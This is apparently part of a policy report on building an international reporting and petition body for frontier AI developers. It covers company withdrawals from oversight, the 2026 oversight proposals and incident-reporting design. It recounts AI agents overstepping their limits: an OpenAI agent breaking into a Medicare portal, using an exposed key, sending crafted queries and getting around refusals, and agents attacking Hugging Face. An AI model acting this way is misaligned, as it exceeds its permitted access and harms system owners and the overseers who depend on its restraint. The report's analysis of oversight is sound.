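The banks still faced outside scrutiny after leaving. The TPI Centre's *State of the Banking Transition 2026* (2026) assesses 36 large banks on 72 indicators and tracks where they are scaling back their commitments. It finds that banks are still at an early stage in supporting the transition. These findings don't show that leaving made the banks' conduct worse, since they might have weakened their plans even if they had stayed.

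AI developers could face the same accusation if they promised each other that they would delay a model. The risk would probably be lower if each developer reported separately to an international body and made no agreement with its competitors.

### A request from the home government

Britain's AI Security Institute is a national body, so its experience in 2026 is only a parallel for international oversight. It relies on developers to provide the models it tests, some before release. In September 2026 the Trump administration reportedly asked American developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to stop sharing models with the institute before release. Anthropic then stopped British officials from reviewing its new model, Claude Mythos 5.1, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*.

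On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed the decision after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. Reuters relayed the story but got no immediate comment from Trump's representatives, OpenAI or Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The public account of the reversal therefore depends heavily on one newspaper.

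LBC calls the original decision a ban, while Reuters describes it as a request. If Reuters is right, the administration interrupted the tests without using any legal power. That is plausible, because a frontier developer depends on its government for contracts, permits and goodwill, which matter much more to it than one British test.

Nothing in the reports suggests that Anthropic objected to how the institute worked, so fairer findings or lighter paperwork would have made no difference. Having a minister who could take the matter up with Washington apparently did help. A committee of independent experts has no minister, so it would need friendly governments to lobby for it.

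Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants to use his country's G20 presidency to draw up "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI. The September episode suggests that such a plan could easily fail, because American developers might agree to every principle and still stop cooperating after a call from the White House.

### Legal exposure

In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help companies that make general-purpose AI models follow the EU's AI Act, which is law. Companies that sign can cite the code as evidence that they obey the Act, while those that refuse must prove this another way and can expect more questions from the Commission.

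On 18 July 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced that Meta would not sign the code, which he said created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. More than 40 European companies had recently asked the Commission to delay parts of the Act, and Kaplan said Meta shared their concerns.

Meta's complaint about uncertainty may have been reasonable, even though the Commission offered the code as a way to reduce it. If a company signs a promise that goes further than the law and then fails to keep it, a regulator or a plaintiff can quote the promise against the company. Some duties were also harder for Meta than for its rivals, because it let anyone download its main models at the time, and a developer cannot easily monitor a model that runs on other people's computers.

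Meta's other choices partly fit this explanation. It signed the Seoul commitments and the White House accord, neither of which a court can enforce. But it stayed out of the equally unenforceable Paris Call, at least at first, so fear of lawsuits cannot fully explain its choices.

Meta was still subject to the Commission's oversight after its refusal. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025 whether or not a company had signed, and the Commission gained the power to fine the models' developers a year later. A body without sanctions has no such law to rely on, so if Meta refused to report to it, the body might get no information from Meta at all.

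### Competition

Anthropic is a clear case of a developer loosening a promise because of its rivals, although the promise was part of the company's own policy and involved no outside body. In its 2023 *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

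Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that making commitments alone made little sense while competitors raced ahead, and that stopping would not help anyone. The new policy adds that if careful developers pause and others continue, the least careful will set the pace. Anthropic replaced the pledge with a promise to publish safety roadmaps and regular reports on the risks of its models.

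Chris Painter of METR, a research group that tests AI models, told Time that the danger might now grow gradually without any single moment that sets off an alarm. Anthropic's old policy could have forced the company to stop if a model passed a certain threshold. Anthropic can now describe the same threshold in a published risk report and carry on.

Kaplan may be right about what a lone pause would achieve. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge, and a promise to pause matters only when pausing is hard. Downs and his colleagues would expect such a promise to last only until it required a real sacrifice. Anthropic kept a less demanding part of its policy in 2025, when it added safeguards to Claude Opus 4, but later removed the part that could have stopped it from training a model.

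The change would also mislead a supervisory body that judged developers by how much they report. Anthropic now promises to publish more about its risks than it did in 2023, so it might score higher for transparency after giving up its strictest limit. The body would need to keep old versions of each promise and ask the company to explain any it had weakened.

### Companies that stayed

Other companies have put up with criticism or rules they disliked. Google said that the EU's code risked slowing the development of AI in Europe, then signed it. Mistral also signed, although its chief executive had joined the call to delay the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and objected to the rest. Refusing to sign would have spared the three companies little, because the Act would have applied to them anyway.

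Meta has kept paying for its Oversight Board despite the Board's criticism, which does the company little harm because it can decline any broad recommendation. But Meta refused the European code. This contrast suggests that a company's decision to engage depends more on what it stands to lose than on a general dislike of oversight.

Bonsucro, the sugar certification body, had more reason to stop engaging, since no law required it to act on the British contact point's finding against it. It still resumed talks with the campaigners and reached an agreement. Bonsucro vouches for other companies' conduct, so leaving a finding about its own unanswered was probably a serious problem. A similar finding may put pressure on an AI developer that sells itself as the safe choice, but perhaps not on one that competes on price.

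These cases do not show how often companies stay engaged, because refusals attract more attention than routine cooperation. Still, harsh criticism alone does not seem to have driven any of these companies away. They resisted when a finding, a signature or a membership threatened to harm them in court, in Washington or in the market.

### What a supervisory body can change

An oversight body has the most control over disputes about its own interpretations. It could publish a new reading of a rule in draft, invite comments and apply it only to later incidents. A developer that still disagreed could take the question to a neutral panel with a fixed deadline, while the body continued with its other cases. The body could also refuse to give companies a veto over its list of cases, like the one the ILO's employers used in 2012.

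An oversight body can only partly limit developers' legal exposure. It can define their duties narrowly, keep sensitive incident reports confidential and state that a report is not an admission of fault. But it can't stop a court in California from ordering a developer to hand over a copy of a report. Only governments can give that protection, and they would have to decide how far they were willing to limit injured people's right to sue in order to provide it.

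Competition between developers is an even harder problem to address. An oversight body could invite developers to promise to adopt a safeguard if their main rivals do too, then announce when enough of them have agreed. This would answer Jared Kaplan's objection to acting alone. But it would fail if one important developer stayed out, and a joint promise to delay models could raise the same antitrust problem that the banks faced.

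No procedure can protect a body from a hostile home government or a change in national politics, but the body can limit what it loses by accepting petitions about companies that have stopped reporting and by testing models once the public can use them. If Washington again told developers to withhold their unreleased models, an international body could still examine them after release, but it could not warn anyone beforehand.

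## How a reporting and petition body for AI developers could be built

In the autumn of 2026, a group of governments, several hundred scientists and the UN Secretary-General each proposed international oversight of frontier AI. All three proposals include incident reporting in some form but not petitions, so a body that also heard complaints would go further than any of them.

### The proposals of autumn 2026

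Finland and Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September. In it, 22 leaders ask for mandatory testing of models before release and for independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

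Convening states would require a reporting duty, because the institution can't call a meeting until somebody tells it that a model can, for example, break into a well-defended network unaided. The developer will usually learn this first, but the leaders did not settle who would tell the institution. They also did not define the thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out.

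The scientists' letter of 13 October is narrower. About 400 researchers, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, want an international body for models that can carry out cyberattacks, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. The body would set containment standards and keep a registry of significant security incidents, which would eventually become public. Developers would at first keep frontier models air-gapped (cut off from outside networks).

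Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the call for international oversight. He argues that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures. The signatories partly agree. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* reports that they call some of the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". A registry would be useful on either view, because engineers can learn from each other's ordinary mistakes.

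Guterres made the broadest request, at the Bridgetown summit on 23 November. He wants states to develop a framework for managing AI risk within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. The framework would include common approaches to testing and basic transparency requirements, UN News reports. Xinhua adds that he wants more openness about near misses as well as serious incidents.

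Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the plan. His envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, told the journalist Mark Leon Goldberg that governments could take it up at a UN dialogue in New York in May 2027 and a Swiss summit in June. The G20 meets in Manchester in December 2027, shortly after Guterres's year ends.

| Proposal | Reporting | Petitions | Penalties | Who has not joined |
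|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish-Norwegian call | Governments share reports of serious incidents | None | None | The United States, China, Britain and France were absent at the launch |
| Scientists' letter | Registry of significant security incidents | None reported | None reported, though the signatories call voluntary promises insufficient | LeCun; governments were not asked to sign |
| Guterres's framework | Transparency about serious incidents and near misses | None | None | No known commitment from the United States or China |

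The last entry is based on Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*, which also notes that the summit's closing declaration contains no firm funding.

Earlier proposals were tougher. In September 2024 a group of scientists proposed an international body to ensure that states adopted model registration, disclosure and "tripwires", as Fortune (2024) reported. A year later, more than 200 public figures called for an agreement on "red lines" for AI with "robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*.

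Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, suggested an international standards body, and the heads of OpenAI and Microsoft endorsed the idea, according to 6abc's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. China has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, favour a system centred on the UN. China might therefore join an international body, but perhaps not one that Western governments designed without it.

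### Too much regulation or too little

The Trump administration rejected a legally binding global oversight body in September 2025, preferring voluntary frameworks and domestic rules, according to Fast Company (2025). Transformer reports that, in its AI Action Plan, the administration complains that too many international efforts have promoted "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct, or have come under the influence of Chinese companies.

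Guterres answers that countries could keep their own rules and agree only on matters such as terminology and comparable tests, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). This deals with the complaint about burdens fairly well. A narrow duty, such as requiring developers to notify the owner of any computer their agents enter without permission, would deal with the complaint about vague codes of conduct.

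Chinese influence is harder to deal with. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese ones 35 and the rest of the world 13, according to an unofficial United Nations transcript. A body that excluded China would therefore miss about a third of these models. If China joined, its officials or experts would have to see some information about American models, and Washington would learn about Chinese incidents in return. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI is among the companies that have disclosed misbehaving agents months late, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. The United States could reasonably insist on some way to check Chinese reports before agreeing to this exchange.

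The opposite objection is that voluntary promises are too weak. At the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, a co-chair said the world did not need more AI principles but "a common way to prove they're being implemented". The scientists who wrote in October agree that promises are not enough.

One reply is that companies can promise to report now and be required to by law later. OpenAI and Anthropic both told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting of AI incidents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Until such laws exist, the critics are right that a company that has only made a promise can keep quiet about its worst incidents. The most practical arrangement is probably for national laws to compel the reports and the international body to collect and compare them.

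Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, argues that the AI Act already covers the risks from rogue AI. That may be true for Europe, but countries such as Australia or Barbados would still depend on European officials to pass on what they learned.

### What a developer would have to report

**Who reports.** The body could take reports from developers, which know their models best, or from their home states, which can compel answers. It could also take them from the state where the harm occurred, which has good reason to be frank but may never notice that an AI agent was involved. If both the developer and the affected state report, the body can compare their accounts, though this means more paperwork. Developers should be the main source, since only they can search their own logs.

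The simplest trigger for a report is harm. The OECD's incident monitor, which uses press articles and AI-generated labels, works this way. According to the label in OECD's *Global Outage Disrupts OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Services* (2026), an outage in July did not by itself cause harm under the monitor's definition. Requiring harm keeps the number of reports manageable but leaves out warnings. The categories in the EU code of practice can also leave gaps. When OpenAI's agents filled a German wiki with their own material, the incident did not clearly fit the code's categories of security breach and serious harm, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

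*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) has a broader trigger for reports. It would have a developer set out the case for a model's safety before release, and would count any event that weakened this case as an incident. If a developer had claimed that its agents could not leave their test environment, an agent that got out would count even if it damaged nothing. This is a good test of whether developers understand their models, but they could avoid reports by claiming very little.

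A workable compromise would require developers to report promptly whenever an agent enters an outside system without authorisation, whatever the damage. They could report near misses in batches every three months. The body would need software and staff to sort the many reports it would receive. OpenAI alone has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents.

The same 2025 proposal would set a 24-hour deadline for developers to notify a government agency. The EU code allows five days for serious security breaches and fifteen for some other serious harms. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which OpenAI introduced on 16 September 2026, covers the publication of cases in which a model acts against its instructions or safety limits. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a little investigation within twelve.

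OpenAI set no deadline for complex cases, including those where it may have to notify someone outside the company, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. A case in which an agent breaks into a stranger's computer could therefore fall into the only group without a deadline.

The body could ask for a brief notice within 24 hours, because a long delay leaves victims exposed, and a full report within 15 days, because rushed reports are incomplete and sometimes mistaken. It would also need to define when these deadlines start running. If they start only when a developer discovers an incident, a company that never checks its logs never has to report. Developers would therefore also need a duty to search for incidents, for instance within two weeks of each large training run. OpenAI says its current search covers about 50 petabytes of data and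 costs more than $500,000 a day, so smaller developers might be able to afford to search only a sample.

Trade secrets and security flaws need different confidentiality rules. The body rarely needs to know how a company trained a model, so a developer could leave that out of its reports. The body needs to know how an agent broke into a system, but publishing this before the owner has fixed the flaw would help other attackers. Under the EU code, reports go to the authorities and not to the public, while the scientists would eventually open their registry. A body could keep technical details confidential for 90 days and then publish them unless the owner showed that the flaw was still open. Without a deadline, developers and embarrassed governments could both keep an incident secret indefinitely.

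### Who could complain, and with what evidence

The body could limit petitions to people an AI system had harmed, as the Optional Protocol does, or accept them from anyone with evidence. Each group of petitioners has its own advantages and problems:

- People and organisations abroad know what happened to them, but often cannot tell which company's agent was responsible.
- Employees may know about incidents that nobody outside has noticed, but they risk their jobs and may have signed confidentiality agreements.
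- Researchers can find patterns across many incidents, though some work for a developer's rivals.
- States have lawyers and investigators, but may use a petition to damage a rival country's companies.

Employees have the strongest case for being allowed to petition an international body. Anyone at OpenAI can flag an incident under its framework, but the company's technical staff decide whether to publish it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. An employee whose report they reject could take it to the body, through a union or campaign group if necessary.

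Campaigners already write letters that amount to petitions. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Americans for Responsible Innovation published a letter in which AI policy leaders asked the Trump administration to investigate. They had no international body to write to if the administration refused.

**Admissibility.** Strict conditions keep out weak and malicious complaints but also exclude people who can't afford lawyers. Petitioners must usually try domestic remedies first, which would be especially awkward here. A Kenyan clinic might have to sue a Californian company in California, or wait for Kenyan police to obtain evidence from the United States. The body could instead require petitioners to write to the developer and wait 30 days. Any time limit should run from the day the petitioner learned of the incident, since an AI agent may have acted months earlier.

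Most victims' only evidence is their own server logs, and many would not know how to read them. High-income countries have about 500 incident-response teams and low-income countries have six, according to figures from Gill in Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. A body that expected petitioners to prove everything would therefore mostly serve rich countries.

The body could ask developers to promise to keep their logs and show them to an independent expert. It could also rely on the legal powers of the developer's home state. The 2025 incident proposal, for example, would let a government agency obtain the information it needed to investigate the cause of an incident. A promise is quicker, but the company can break it. Legal powers are firmer but depend on the government's willingness to use them. If both failed, the body could accept the claims in a well-supported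 petition that the developer had not answered, as the Human Rights Committee did over Eduardo Bleier's disappearance. It should be more reluctant to do this when the home state has forbidden the developer to answer.

### Publication, follow-up and money

The body could publish only totals, describe incidents without naming anyone, or name the developer. Customers and regulators can do little with totals. They can act on reports that name the developer, but engineers may write more cautiously if names are published. The body could therefore leave names out of reports on near misses and include them in findings on petitions and in cases of unauthorised access.

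Ranking developers by the number of incidents they report would mislead readers. OpenAI is spending heavily to search its past runs, so it will probably report more incidents than a developer that has hardly searched its own. Each developer's total should therefore appear beside the share of its runs that it has searched. Counts based on press reports have a similar problem. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh cite figures from the OECD's monitor that rose from about 400 incidents in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. Much of that increase could reflect growing press coverage of AI, and the monitor misses incidents that journalists don't know about.

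To follow up on a finding, the body could ask the developer for a written answer, ask the petitioner to comment on that answer, or send an expert to check. Written answers take little effort but are easy to fake. Expert checks are more reliable but need the developer's consent, so the body could save them for serious cases. It could also state in each finding what would count as proof of a fix, as Meta's Oversight Board does. For example, a developer that had promised to cut off an agent's internet access could let an evaluator try to reach an outside website from the test environment.

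Money from the UN's regular budget would give every country a stake but would leave the body exposed to late American payments. Voluntary grants are easier to arrange but also easier to withdraw. Guterres has proposed a capacity-building fund with a target of about $3 billion in initial pledges, but Berliner Zeitung notes that the summit declaration names no donors. A levy on developers would make those who create the risk pay for the oversight. Governments should collect the levy and pass it on, so that a company could not stop paying after an unwelcome finding. That requires a law in each participating country, and the developers that would pay the most are based in the United States.

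### The break-in at the Medicare portal

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching spending on skin medicines in the Australian state of Victoria. When it could not get the figures in the normal way, it found a flaw in a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful*, the agent did not obtain individual patient records.

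Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs most of the timeline from almost 100 pages of messages that the government tabled in parliament. All times are Australian.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4 to 5 am | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
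| 11 September, 2.12 pm | The agency's staff find the email |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw, tell the Australian Signals Directorate and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it |
| 28 September | OpenAI apologises |

Some reports date the break-in to 18 June, presumably because it was still the 18th in the United States. The date of discovery is less certain. TechRadar gives mid-August in one passage and July in another, while the tabled documents show only that OpenAI knew by 12 August.

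OpenAI therefore took up to 54 days to find the break-in and at least 29 more to report it. It attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, later told the inquiry that the company had learned to notify people even when it has only partial information. OpenAI also admitted in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that it should have handled its response better.

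Some of the delay was Australia's fault. OpenAI had written to an address that the public uses for security tips, and nobody read the email for almost 36 hours. The agency then took another four days to confirm the flaw. In its briefing for the minister, it rated the impact as low and found no regulatory implications. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles also called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

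### The same break-in with a supervisory body

Suppose an international body had existed in June 2026 and OpenAI had promised to notify it and the system's owner within 24 hours of discovering any unauthorised access, and to provide a full report after 15 days.

Services Australia would have heard by 13 August, four weeks earlier than it did. The body could have sent the notice to an official Australia had named for the purpose, so the AI Safety Institute would not have waited nine days to learn of it. The portal could have gone offline in August, before anyone else found the same flaw.

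The full report might also have disclosed that OpenAI's models had found an exposed access key for a Victorian health reporting system and sent crafted queries to a New South Wales database on fires. A single agency would see only its own part of this. A body with all the reports could have warned other governments that agents looking for statistics were trying to get around refusals.

The reporting duty would not have shortened the first 54 days, because OpenAI started its wider search only after the Hugging Face attack in July. A duty to search within two weeks of a run could have brought the notice forward to early July, if the search had found the break-in. OpenAI might also have argued that it had not "discovered" anything until it finished validating the facts, so the deadline would have to run from the first credible sign of a break-in. If the duty had covered only serious harm, OpenAI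 could have pointed out that Australia itself rated the impact as low.

A petition would have helped less at first, because nobody in Australia knew about the break-in before 10 September. Kwon agreed that it might never have been discovered if OpenAI had not written. After OpenAI wrote, Services Australia or the Australian government could have petitioned as the injured party. A patient could not have claimed to be a victim, since the agent opened no patient records. A patients' group could have petitioned only under a rule like the Aarhus Convention's, which does not require petitioners to have suffered harm.

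The petitioners could have asked why OpenAI gave an agent with reduced safeguards access to the open internet, and requested that the company keep its logs. The petition would probably have stalled at two points. If the body had required petitioners to use domestic remedies first, the petition would have had to wait for Australia's taskforce, which was considering whether OpenAI had committed a crime. OpenAI could also have refused to hand over its logs, or the US government could have told it to refuse.

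Australia managed quite well without an international body. Kwon flew in from the United States to answer questions in parliament within weeks of the announcement, and few international committees could have arranged a hearing so quickly. The government is considering compulsory reporting and plans AI safety legislation for 2027. Barbados would probably find it much harder to get an OpenAI executive to a hearing, so a petition body would be worth more to it than to Australia.

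The body could also have compared companies in a finding. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had looked for similar cases involving Australian government systems and found none. The body could have asked how many runs Anthropic had searched and whether anyone outside the company had checked the result.

### Consequences that others could attach

The European Commission could treat a finding as a reason to open its own investigation under the AI Act, but it would need its own evidence of a breach of European law before it could impose a fine. The Medicare case would be difficult because the agent was an internal model and the victim was in Australia, so the Commission might first have to decide whether the Act applied. Fines are most useful where the same weakness also threatens Europeans.

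**Procurement.** A government could refuse to buy from a developer that had not answered a finding. It needs no treaty for this and can write the condition into its next contract, much as Canada warned China Gold about trade support. But there are only a few frontier developers, and a ministry that already depends on one may be reluctant to switch. A milder rule would let the developer bid if it published a plan to fix the problem.

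Gill has suggested that insurance could cover risks that remain after other precautions. Insurers might charge more to developers with bad findings against them, so carelessness would cost developers money without a regulator's involvement. Insurers would need detailed incident data to set these premiums well. A developer with large reserves could go uninsured unless a government made insurance compulsory.

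**Market access.** In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, Macron argued that companies should have to agree to the principles of the Paris Call to enter markets. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* contains a stricter version, in which states would make access depend on compliance with global standards. The difference matters because OpenAI has already signed the Paris Call, so it would meet Macron's condition even if it took three months to report the next break-in.

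Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants to attach a condition to the sale of AI models. She agreed that her government should be able to cut off a model in an emergency and that a developer should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank. A developer could decline to sell in a country as small as Barbados more easily than it could give up Europe, so small states would need to set the same terms together or copy those of a larger market.

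### Whether penalties would silence developers

A developer that expects a fine for every incident it reports has a reason to stop looking for incidents. Suppose reporting an incident costs a developer *a* in fines and lost business. If the developer hides the incident, outsiders discover it with probability *q*, and the developer then loses *a* plus a penalty *h* for hiding it. Reporting is cheaper only if *a* is less than *q* × (*a* + *h*), so *h* must be greater than *a* × (1 − *q*) ÷ *q*.

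With invented numbers, if *a* is 2 and *q* is 0.2, the penalty for hiding must exceed 8. A penalty just over 2 is enough if *q* rises to 0.5, or if *q* stays at 0.2 but *a*, the developer's loss from reporting, falls to 0.5. For an incident like the Medicare break-in, which Australia might never have noticed, *q* is very low, so the penalty would have to be enormous. Leniency towards developers that report promptly is probably more realistic.

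This calculation leaves out conscience, leaks by staff and the value of a good reputation, all of which favour reporting. It also assumes that the developer knows about the incident, so regulators would also have to penalise developers for failing to look for incidents.

Penalties could also give developers a reason to leave. If findings lead to fines, and only companies that report to the body face findings, a company could easily avoid fines by leaving. Governments could prevent this by applying the same conditions to developers that have left.

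A European market condition works only while the developers' home government tolerates it. American officials could call it a trade barrier and ask their companies to stop cooperating, as they reportedly did with Britain's AI Security Institute. Attaching consequences to findings would also make developers fight harder over each one, as employers did at the ILO over the right to strike.

A body could reduce both problems by keeping incident reports separate from petitions. Governments would agree not to fine developers for incidents they reported on time, but would impose consequences for late or false reports and for unanswered findings. Some careless developers would therefore escape fines. Developers should still have to pay compensation, because a bank in Barbados that loses money to an AI agent loses the same amount however promptly the developer reports the incident.
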